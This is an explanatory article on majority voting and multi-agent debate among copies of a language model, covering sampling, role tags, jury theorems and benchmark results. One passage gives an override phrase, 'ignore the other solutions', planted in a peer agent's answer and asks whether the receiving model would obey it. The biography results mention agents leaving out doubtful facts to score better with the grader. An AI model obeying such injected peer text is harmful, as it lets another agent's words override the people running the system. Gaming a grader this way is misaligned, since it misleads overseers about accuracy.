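# Debate and voting among copies of a language model: whether they reduce errors, and who said what to whom

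## How copies of a language model vote, debate and read one another's messages

Voting and debate are two ways to get a more reliable answer from a language model by asking it more than once. In a vote, several copies of the model answer a question separately and a program picks the most frequent answer. In multi-agent debate, the copies also read one another's answers and may revise their own before the count. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed voting over repeated answers from one model and called it self-consistency. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) added the reading and revising, and reported better answers than voting gave. The procedure has changed little since then, and *L-MAD* (2026), which tests debate on legal reasoning,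 describes a typical protocol with almost the same steps.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the step. Each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so two runs that differ at a single token can produce different answers.

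Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model has to write down 15 × 21, and it gives the correct 315 a probability of 0.8 and the incorrect 305 a probability of 0.2. At temperature 1, it writes 305 one time in five. The chance of that error falls to about 6% at temperature 0.5 and rises to a third at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

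Different chains of reasoning can lead to the same final answer, so *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of every chain that ends in it. A higher temperature makes the reasoning more varied and the answers less consistent. Wang and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. Du and colleagues' published code sets no temperature, so their copies ran at the provider's default.

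Copies of a model often give different answers even at temperature 0, which should make their answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause mainly to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then makes the totals differ very slightly, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. tianpan.co's *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026) reports that in the company's own test, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, which first diverged around the 103rd token. Users also can't always choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default.

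Researchers can also make copies differ on purpose by giving them different instructions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses greedy decoding throughout and gives the agents prompts about how they relate to one another. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) assumes in its theory that identical copies answer the same question and differ only because of sampling.

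### Instances, context windows and role tags

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own input and output. Instances of the same model share everything the model learned in training but differ in the text each has in front of it. An agent is an instance with a task or role in a larger system. In the simplest debates every agent has the same task, so "agent" and "instance" refer to the same thing.

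A model keeps nothing between requests. In *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) call the requests stateless and explain that a program therefore has to include in each one whatever the model needs to know about what happened before. This text is the context. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once.

Debates can reach the limit of the context window because every round adds more answers to each copy's input. When Du and colleagues raised the number of agents, the pasted answers no longer fitted, so they had a model summarise them first. They also noticed that in long debates the models attended mostly to the latest answers, even when the earlier ones still fitted. A chat product may drop old text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, warns that ChatGPT truncates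 very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts remain in the model's input.

The context is a sequence of messages, each with a role tag that shows what kind of source the text comes from. In OpenAI's scheme, "system" stands for the company, "developer" for whoever built the application, "user" for the end user, "assistant" for the model and "tool" for the output of another program. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) documents the raw text format for the company's gpt-oss models. A special marker opens each message, the name of the role follows, a second marker introduces the content and a third closes the message. To ask what 2 + 2 is, a program writes the question as a complete user message, then opens an assistant message, which the model continues with its answer. If a second question follows, the program sends everything again, with the first answer included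 in the input as a finished assistant message.

Models learn in training to treat role tags as a ranking of authority. Under the Model Spec, an instruction in a user message applies unless something higher up overrides it, while assistant and tool messages have no authority of their own. But a role tag doesn't reliably show who wrote a message, because the application can assign any role to any message. OpenAI lets developers submit assistant messages that the model never wrote, and describes the user role as covering end users' input or "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". In a debate, the other agents' answers usually go in user messages.

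### Three instances and one sum

Suppose a program sends the same question, in separate requests, to three instances of one model, A, B and C. The question is 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, which Du and colleagues give as a sample of their arithmetic task. The products are 315 and 81, so the right answer is 12 + 315 − 81 = 246. B and C answer 246, but A writes 305 for 15 × 21 and ends with 236. These separate first answers make up round 0.

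To take a majority vote, the program then extracts the final number from each text and counts the answers. Two instances answered 246 and one answered 236, so the output is 246. The working doesn't affect the count. Despite the name, the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. If five instances answered 246, 246, 236, 256 and 264, the output would still be 246. If all three instances had disagreed, the program would have needed a rule for ties. Du and colleagues' code keeps the tied answer that comes first in the list.

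A program can count votes only if it can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy with numbers and multiple-choice letters. Du and colleagues also tested short biographies of computer scientists, but left the majority vote out of that comparison because two biographies rarely match.

In a debate the program carries on to round 1, in which every agent reads the previous answers and answers again. It now assembles a new input for A. With the wording of Du and colleagues' arithmetic prompts, that input has these parts, in this order:

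| Part of A's input in round 1 | Whose words | Role tag |
|---|---|---|
| The sum, with a request to state the answer at the end | The experimenters' | user |
| A's own working from round 0, ending in 236 | A's | assistant |
| "These are the recent/updated opinions from other agents:" | The experimenters' | user |
| B's working, ending in 246, after the words "One agent response" | B's | user |
| C's working, ending in 246, after the same words | C's | user |
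| "Use these opinions carefully as additional advice, can you provide an updated answer?" | The experimenters' | user |

The last four rows form a single message. It contains the words of the experimenters, of B and of C under one tag, which nominally stands for a human user, although there isn't one. The message doesn't name B or C.

A never receives B's answer directly. The program stored B's answer, copied it into a template and sent the result to A. It could have shortened, omitted or altered the answer without A being able to tell. The same is true of A's own answer, 236. Because requests are stateless, A has no memory of writing it, and the main sign that it did is the assistant tag. If the program had swapped A's working with B's, A would have had no record of its own to check against.

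The example code in Microsoft's *Multi-Agent Debate* uses AutoGen, the company's software framework for building systems of agents. Four solvers work on a school mathematics problem, and each sees the answers of two neighbours. The software component that runs a solver collects the neighbours' answers, writes a prompt around them and sends that prompt to itself. It then records the prompt in the solver's history with the source "user". The format for passing on answers has fields for the text, the question, the extracted number and the round, but none for the sender. The solvers therefore can't see who wrote what, but someone reading the log on the operator's screen can, because it gives the solver's name and the round number above every answer.

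Small formatting choices in the template may matter too. Du and colleagues' code puts each peer's answer between rows of backticks, which programmers use to set off quoted material. Microsoft's code inserts the answer without any markers. Under the Model Spec, quoted text in a user message has no authority, while unquoted text has the user's authority. If B's answer included "ignore the other solutions", then on a literal reading of those rules, and if the backticks count as quotation, A should disregard the phrase in Du and colleagues' set-up but obey it in Microsoft's.

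In the same round, B reads A's 236 and C's 246, and C reads A's 236 and B's 246. Du and colleagues' program goes through the agents one at a time, but it always gives them answers from the previous round, so B sees A's old 236 even if A has already changed it. Suppose A rechecks 15 × 21, finds its mistake and changes its answer to 246, while B and C keep theirs. The final vote is then three to none for 246. In a second revision, the program would add the new answers below the old ones, so A's input would contain six answers, two of its own and four from its peers.

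Papers count rounds differently, so "a two-round debate" is ambiguous. In Microsoft's log, the separate first answers are round 0. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* call them round 1. In Du and colleagues' code, the setting "rounds = 2" produces one first answer and one revision.

Debates also end in different ways. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, reports that majority voting makes up 46.4% of the ways debates reach a result, and full consensus, where the agents talk until all of them agree, 20.6%. The rest include weighted votes, scores and averages. Some designs stop before full consensus. In one set-up in *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026), three agents must mark each new answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the previous ones, and the debate stops once at least half mark agreement. In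 another, they debate for three rounds and then vote on the answers they see, so an agent can back a peer's answer over its own.

### Debate among peers and debate before a judge

"Debate" can also mean a different procedure, in which the debaters are opponents and a separate judge decides. Du and colleagues contrast their method with a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which AI agents take turns arguing and a human assesses the exchange. In Khan et al. (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two expert models each argued for a different answer, and a non-expert model or person chose between them. The sample code of AgentScope, another framework for agents, has an affirmative side, a negative side instructed to disagree, and a moderator that declares when the debate is over and what the correct answer is.

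In the arithmetic example, the judged version might assign 236 to A and 246 to B and make C the judge. A would then have to keep defending 236 even after finding the slip, because switching to 246 would leave the judge with only one side of the case. In a debate among peers, the designers hope A will switch, since copies that agree are supposed to have found the answer. Assigned opponents never agree, so the judge has to choose the answer. A good result for one kind of debate is therefore weak evidence about the other.

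### Two questions about the same three copies

In the example, the debate added nothing because the vote at round 0 had already returned 246. If B had made the same mistake as A, the vote would have returned 236. A debate might then correct the answer, if C's working led A and B to recheck the multiplication, or it might make the error unanimous, if C adopted the answer its two peers shared. Debate reduces errors, rather than just producing agreement, if the first outcome is more common than the second. The reduction must also be large enough to justify the extra reading and writing.

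Suppose C does change its answer and all three copies end on 236. Explaining why requires knowing whose message changed C's answer, and whether C took that message for a peer's opinion, a user's instruction or its own earlier work. This may be hard for C, or anyone reading the log afterwards, to tell, because all three copies are the same model, their answers reached one another without names, and a program chose every word that C read.

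## The case for voting: independent mistakes cancel out

People who favour voting think the instances should never see one another's work. In the sum above, an instance that makes a mistake might end on 236, 256 or 264, while every instance that gets the arithmetic right ends on 246. If the mistakes are independent, they'll rarely produce the same number, so a program can find the right answer by counting votes. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that, in reasoning generally, correct solutions agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do, even when they reach it by different routes. If B had read A's working first, it might have copied A's value of 305 for 15 × 21, and its vote for 236 would have added no information.

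### The jury theorem

The mathematics dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that such theorems concern how likely a majority is to be correct when it chooses between two alternatives, one of which is objectively right. Condorcet also assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right and that voters err independently.

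Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Three voters are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five voters and 90.1% with nine, and it approaches 100% as more join. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

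Independence is the doubtful assumption, because copies of one model share their training and often their mistakes. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that two wrong answers from the same model are more likely to match when its reasoning mode is on.

### More than two possible answers

Most questions have more than one possible wrong answer, which can help the vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the supporters' view that the correct answer can win even if a model gives it only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are spread over several options. The table shows the chance that a vote is right in three cases, assuming that voters are independent and ties are broken at random.

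| Voters | Right answer 70%, one wrong answer 30% | Right answer 40%, three wrong answers 20% each | Right answer 40%, one wrong answer 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 44.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 50.9% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 59.9% | 26.7% |

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version. Suppose there are K possible answers, the right one is the most likely, and Δ is its margin, meaning its probability minus that of the runner-up. If the number of voters N is greater than K/Δ², then

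P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The proof compares each answer's share of the vote with its underlying probability. A wrong answer can win only if the differences between the two, added up over all the answers, come to at least Δ, which rarely happens in a large enough vote. But halving the margin Δ quadruples the number of voters the theorem requires.

The bound is very loose. In the table's middle case, Δ is 0.2 and K is 4, so the theorem only applies above 100 voters. At 101 voters it guarantees almost nothing, although the right answer would win about 99% of such votes. For voters who are right more than half the time, Choi and colleagues give a simpler bound, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), where p is each voter's chance of being right. For nine voters who are each right 70% of the time, it guarantees that the majority is right at least 51% of the time, when the true figure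 is 90.1%. I think these results help explain what voting depends on, but they're of little use for choosing the size of a group.

Choi and colleagues also had five copies of a model vote on answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised accuracy from 81% to 99% on arithmetic and from 87% to 94% on school maths problems, but by only about 1.5 points on two multiple-choice tests of common sense. This fits the theory, because wrong answers can vary far more when they are numbers than when they are multiple-choice letters. The contrast was weaker with Llama3.1-8B, which gained 16 points on arithmetic and 10 on one of the common-sense tests.

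### When the most likely answer is wrong

Voting favours whichever answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose that 60% of the time the model gives the same wrong answer to 15 × 21, and the other 40% of the time it is right. The last column of the table shows this case, where one instance is right 40% of the time and a vote of nine only 26.7%. In the middle column, accuracy also starts at 40% but rises to 59.9%. So a model's accuracy on a question shows whether voting will help only if it is above one half.

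*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 answers per question from each of two small models and compared a vote over all 64 with a single answer. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

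Both results can hold because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. An answer that a model gives more than half the time will win a large vote, so a large vote can only lower accuracy on questions the model gets right less than half the time, and the loss can't be much more than 50 points. But with four options, the right answer can lead with just over 25% of the votes, in which case voting can add nearly 75 points. Bahuguna's largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70. These questions were very hard for such small models, so voting probably harms a much smaller share of questions in ordinary use. Still, the *Hitchhiker's Guide* is wrong to list steady improvement with more samples as a general property of voting.

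### Self-consistency and what followed

Before self-consistency, models usually wrote out their reasoning once, with greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions per question and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B improved from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2-20B, the smallest of the four models they tested, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, since a model that is right 4% of the time will seldom give the right answer more often than any wrong one.

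One of their examples asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both sampled solutions gave the correct answer, 25.

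Most of the improvement came from the first five or ten samples. Weighting each solution by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length, made almost no difference on GSM8K (74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain count). Sampling worked better than varying the prompt. With LaMDA-137B, a vote over 40 samples scored 27.7%, compared with 19.2% for a vote over 40 orderings of the worked examples in the prompt.

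Wang and colleagues found that the winning answer was more often right when more samples agreed on it, and suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence. This didn't hold on Bahuguna's harder questions. Where Llama's answers agreed most, the vote was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than where they agreed least. Bahuguna also tried stopping after eight answers if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise holding the full vote. This saved samples but didn't improve accuracy.

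Stronger models make fewer errors for voting to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on the maths test MATH-500 with one answer and 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo considers this wasteful, although it removed four fifths of the remaining errors. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples, or one question out of 250. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, possibly because Loo had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

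A vote also can't return an answer that no instance gave. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, collected 16 answers from each of three reasoning models to each of 150 competition maths questions. The vote was right in 78% of cases, and the 16 answers included the right one in 88%. When the vote was wrong, they included the right one 43% of the time, so a better way of counting couldn't have fixed most of the errors.

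Ma and Zhang then generated eight more answers and replaced the original if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model almost never changed the result. It was more useful to have the model write programs and run them on a computer. When the rule required six of eight programs to agree, it corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Adding a more accurate second model could also improve a weaker model's results, but the combination never clearly beat the second model alone.

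### Voting on every step of a long task

Voting on complete answers works badly for long tasks, because a mistake at any step can spoil the whole answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, voted on each step instead. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of making them all correctly.

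Each instance made a single move. It received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. The program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, then used the winning position as the input for the next step. A step took three votes if the first three answers agreed, and more if they differed.

If the right answer has probability p, and a single wrong answer has the rest, then requiring a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

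1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99.9%, a lead of two would give about a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model.

Splitting the task matters because votes have to match before a program can count them. If each instance made a thousand moves at a time, two answers would rarely be identical, and few would be entirely correct. Assigning m steps to each instance adds a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹ to the formula for the expected cost, where p is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

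The program also discarded replies that were too long or had the wrong format, instead of repairing them. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would explain, and the filter reduced the number of such steps. Even so, step 10,241 took 18 votes. Some instances read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and took the bottom disk for the top one. Two of the competing answers contained the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the program counted them separately, which split the wrong votes.

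This is strong evidence that voting can make a model reliable at carrying out a known procedure, but much weaker evidence about problems where the model has to find the procedure, because the prompt supplied the strategy. The method also needs the right move to be the most likely one at every step. If a wrong move had been the most likely at even one step, the run would probably have failed, and requiring a larger lead in votes would have made failure more likely.

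### Letting uncertain voters delegate

A majority vote ignores how certain each voter is and how it reasoned. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) use both kinds of information in a method based on liquid democracy, in which people can pass their votes to others. They drew 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group acts as one voter and backs its most frequent answer.

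The more a group's eight answers agree, the more of its vote it keeps. It delegates the rest to groups with similar reasoning. To measure similarity, another model converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, and the program subtracts the average for that question, because texts about the same question otherwise look nearly alike. Groups that receive votes keep and pass on shares of them in the same way until all the voting weight has settled on answers, and the answer with the most weight wins.

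On one philosophy question, ten groups backed the wrong answer, D, and six backed the right one, I. The ten had reached D by largely unrelated arguments, while the six had argued alike. On average, D's supporters kept 29% of their votes and gave over half of the rest to I's supporters. Answer I won with 8.94 of the 16 votes.

Sakai and colleagues derive a condition for such reversals in a simplified model with two sides. The minority wins if

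n(r₁λ₁ − r₂λ₂) > the majority's lead,

where n is the number of voters, r is the ratio of delegated to kept votes on each side, and λ is the share of delegated votes that crosses to the other side. The subscript 1 stands for the majority and 2 for the minority. In the philosophy example the left side is about 5.4 and the lead is 4, so the result flips. A 12–4 majority is safe if its members keep at least two thirds of their votes.

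The condition can hold whichever side is right. On an engineering question with a 7–7 tie, the groups backing the wrong answer were more consistent, so delegation chose that answer. Over the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, delegation still scored 42.2% against 40.7% for the majority. But the majority score counted the 16 groups' choices and marked every tie wrong, so part of the gain may come from breaking ties. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority. Those tests used only eight answers per question and far fewer questions than the MMLU-Pro comparison, so they could have missed a gain of 1.5 points. Delegation looks like a small improvement so far, and it needs testing on stronger models.

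### Answers that a program can count

Free-form answers, such as the biographies in Du and colleagues' study, rarely match word for word, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Wang and colleagues restricted self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but thought it could extend to free-form text given a good measure of agreement. One later approach, Universal Self-Consistency, has the model choose the most coherent of its responses. Another groups texts by meaning, and a program could then count the answers in each group. Choi and colleagues suggest treating texts as equivalent when they are similar enough, for instance in wording or reasoning steps, but in their own test on news summaries they held no vote and reported the score of the best agent.

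In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues avoided comparing texts by having some agents propose ways to divide up the problem and others vote for one of the proposals. This turned an open question into a multiple-choice one, but the voters had to judge the proposals and could no longer solve the problem separately. Similarity thresholds have a different problem, because two biographies that give different birth years could count as the same answer under a loose threshold, while every biography might get a single vote under a strict one.

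## The case for debate: an argument can correct a majority

Supporters of debate start with a case where voting fails. If A and B both make the slip in 15 × 21, a vote returns 236 however good C's working is. But if A and B read C's working, they may redo the multiplication and change their answers. Checking a step is often easier than getting it right unaided, so an agent may recognise a correct step that it missed on its own.

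When the vote was wrong on Ma and Zhang's competition problems, the right answer was often among the 16 answers, so an argument for it might have corrected the majority. Debate might also fix some errors where none of the 16 was right, because agents can reach a new answer after reading one another's.

Arguments should matter most when the agents know different things. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) borrows a test from social psychology in which every agent receives some facts that the whole group has and some that only it has. The group can identify the best option only by combining them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a version with four agents and two options, where the shared facts favour the wrong one. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85%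 of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%, which is below chance, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. So an argument can overturn a majority, but with most of these models it usually didn't. In an ordinary debate, all the copies receive the same question, so a peer can offer better reasoning but rarely a new fact.

### The first results

Du and colleagues tested debate on six tasks, using three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. The copies did arithmetic, solved school maths problems, wrote biographies and answered multiple-choice exam questions from a test called MMLU. They also suggested chess moves, which a chess engine scored by the advantage they gave, and named a square that a given chess piece could legally move to. Most tasks had 100 questions.

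| Task | One answer | One agent reviewing its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Choice of chess move (engine's score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Exam questions (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

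Debate scored highest on all six tasks, but only three included a vote for comparison. Du and colleagues left the vote out for biographies and for the exam questions, even though the multiple-choice exam answers would have been easy to count. Debate clearly beat voting on arithmetic, but on school maths its lead was four questions in 100, about the size of the standard error. Debate also used more computation. The vote counted three answers, while a debate with one revision produces six and requires the agents to read each other's answers.

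Du and colleagues describe debate as a combination of self-review and sampling several answers, but debate raised scores by more than the two combined. On arithmetic, self-review added 5.1 points, voting 2.0 and debate 14.8. On school maths, self-review lost 2 points, voting gained 4 and debate gained 8. This suggests that reading a peer's answer helps in itself. A better test would have had three agents review their own work separately and then vote.

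In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done. Du and colleagues report many such cases but don't give a rate. In one, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both got a maths problem wrong, and ChatGPT then used Bard's incorrect solution to reach the correct answer. These cases are good evidence that debate does more than count votes, but weaker evidence that the peers' arguments made the difference, because an agent can also fix a mistake on a second attempt alone, as the self-review scores on arithmetic show.

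When the prompt presented the other agents' answers as "additional advice", the agents kept their own views for longer, and the debates took more rounds but ended in better answers. Telling the three agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the score on exam questions from 71.1% to 74.2%.

Some of the gain on biographies may come from the agents saying less. They tended to disagree about facts the model was unsure of, and then to leave them out. ChatGPT graded each biography against a list of true facts, and the score ignored any fact on which its verdict was "uncertain". A biography that omitted a doubtful date could therefore score better than one that guessed it wrongly. Du and colleagues also saw debates in which all the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

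### Why self-review may not be enough

Asking one model to check its own work takes less computation than running a debate. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that self-review fails because of "degeneration of thought", in which a model that is confident in an answer stops producing new ideas when it reviews that answer, even if the answer is wrong. They had models review or debate an answer for five rounds and measured how often each round contradicted the one before. Models reviewing their own answers seldom contradicted the previous round.

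In one example, a model must work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The model divides the larger circumference by the smaller and answers 3. When it reviews its work, it confirms that it understood the problem and used the correct formula, and answers 3 again. The right answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. In the debate, a second agent, instructed to disagree with the first, notices the extra turn.

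Liang and colleagues' debates have an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge that can stop the exchange early. They gave 200 trick questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 that Du and colleagues used. The model scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-review, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with debate. They also tested translation of ambiguous Chinese sentences, including one that literally means "eat up an enemy division". Self-review kept the literal translation, while debate produced "eliminate". On sentences with ambiguous words, human raters scored translations from debate 3.78 out of 5, those from self-review 3.43 and single translations 3.14.

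The trick questions suit this method unusually well. GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong about three times in four, so an agent instructed to contradict it would usually be right to do so. On questions that a model mostly gets right, the same instruction would make the agent argue against correct answers. The vote may also have been a weak baseline. Liang and colleagues say they ran their experiments at temperature 0, and if that included the vote, its samples would have been nearly identical. They did not give the methods equal amounts of computation either. In the translation test, the sampling baseline chose among four candidates, while a debate could run for three rounds with two debaters and a judge.

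More disagreement didn't always help. When the prompt told debaters to disagree on every point, they did so 98.8% of the time, but the translations were worse than with a milder prompt. The milder prompt said that debaters need not fully agree, because the aim was to find the correct answer. Liang and colleagues suspect that constant opposition turns a debate into an attempt to win. Forcing debates to continue after the first round also made the translations worse.

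### When reading peers raises accuracy

Reading other answers helps only if right answers change more minds than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues, who proved the voting bound described earlier, also have a simple model of debate in which this doesn't happen. Each agent assigns points to every possible answer, picks an answer with probability proportional to its points, and adds a point to an answer each time it reads it. Suppose an agent has two points for the right answer, 246, and one for 236, so it answers 246 two thirds of the time, as does its only peer. The agent's chance of being right rises to 3/4 if the peer answers 246 and falls to 2/4 if the peer answers 236. Since the peer answers 246 two thirds of the time, the average is still exactly 2/3.

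*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, changes this result by letting agents state how confident they are. Suppose wrong answers are stated with half as much confidence and so add only half a point. Reading the wrong answer, 236, then lowers the agent's chance of being right to 2/3.5, or 57%, and the average after the exchange rises to 69%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

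Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a different ingredient, the agent's own assessment of the arguments, which they call private critique. If peers are on average as accurate as the agent, its expected chance of being right after a round is

p + δ/(S + C),

where p is its chance before the round, S is the total of its tally and C is the number of points the round adds. The critique advantage, δ, measures how much more support the agent's critique gives to the right answer than it would if it merely followed p. In the example, suppose the agent adds one point for the peer's answer and one for its own check, which is right 90% of the time. Then δ is 0.9 − 0.67 = 0.23, S is 3, C is 2, and the chance of being right rises from 67% to 71%.

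This puts the case for debate in a testable form. If δ is zero, the arguments do not improve the agents' average accuracy. If it is positive, debate helps, but by less each round because S keeps growing. Liu and colleagues also show that a vote becomes less useful as the agents' answers become more alike, which they give as a reason accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then falls.

### Different first answers and stated confidence

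Zhu and colleagues tried to improve both the answers that agents start from and the way they respond to one another. They drew ten answers and kept five that included as many different answers as possible, rather than starting the debate with five random ones. If only one of the ten is right, this makes the right answer much more likely to enter the debate. But it can hurt when the model is usually right. If eight of the ten answers are the correct 246 and the others are 236 and 256, the selected five include both wrong answers, and the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 60%.

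The selection raised the share of questions where at least one of the five starting answers was right, from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. But in ordinary debates, the variety of the starting answers accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how much debate helped.

They then trained the models to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer and to consider the other agents' confidence. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones. With both changes, five agents debating for five rounds beat a vote on all six benchmarks, which cover school maths, common sense, general knowledge and science. The gains ranged from 0.2 points to 6.2 points on GPQA, the hard science test that Bahuguna used, where Llama scored 29.0% with a vote and 35.2% with the debate. Debate without these changes often did worse than the vote. On school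 maths, for example, Qwen scored 84.7% after an ordinary debate and 90.8% with a vote.

The comparison favours debate, because the vote counted only five answers, while the full method generated about 30. A vote over the ten answers the method first drew would have been a fairer test. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from confidence. Zhu and colleagues trained a version that learned to pick the best answer from its peers' responses, without a reward for accurate confidence. With Llama, it scored 35.0% on GPQA and 89.1% on school maths, almost the same as the full method's 35.2% and 89.0%. With Qwen, it scored lower on school maths, with 89.3% against the full method's 93.2%.

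### Training models to use their peers' answers

Models usually learn to reason by solving problems alone, so they may have had little practice in weighing someone else's solution. Liu and colleagues add that practice to training. The model answers a maths problem eight times, and a program picks one solution that reaches the most common answer and one that reaches the second most common. The program shows the model both solutions, in random order so that the model can't use position as a clue, and asks for a final answer. The model receives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, both on its first attempts and after reading the pair.

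They tested three Qwen models on four sets of competition maths problems, with five agents and one round of debate. Without the debate training, debate barely changed the result. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 54.2% with a vote and 53.6% after debate. With the training, it averaged 56.7% with a vote and 61.6% after debate. Nearly all the gain from debate came from the three harder sets, which are small. On MATH500, the largest and easiest set, debate added 0.2 points.

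These votes counted five answers, while the debates generated ten. Liu and colleagues also report votes over 32 answers on the three harder sets and over four on MATH500, which gives the last column here:

| Model, after debate training | Vote over 5 answers (%) | After debate (%) | Vote over 32 answers, or 4 on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
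| Qwen3-8B-Base | 56.7 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

The larger vote beat debate with all three models, though it used about three times as many answers on the harder sets. These results show that models can learn to revise in the right direction, but not that debate is the best use of ten answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that debate did better than a single agent but had no advantage over a vote over nine samples.

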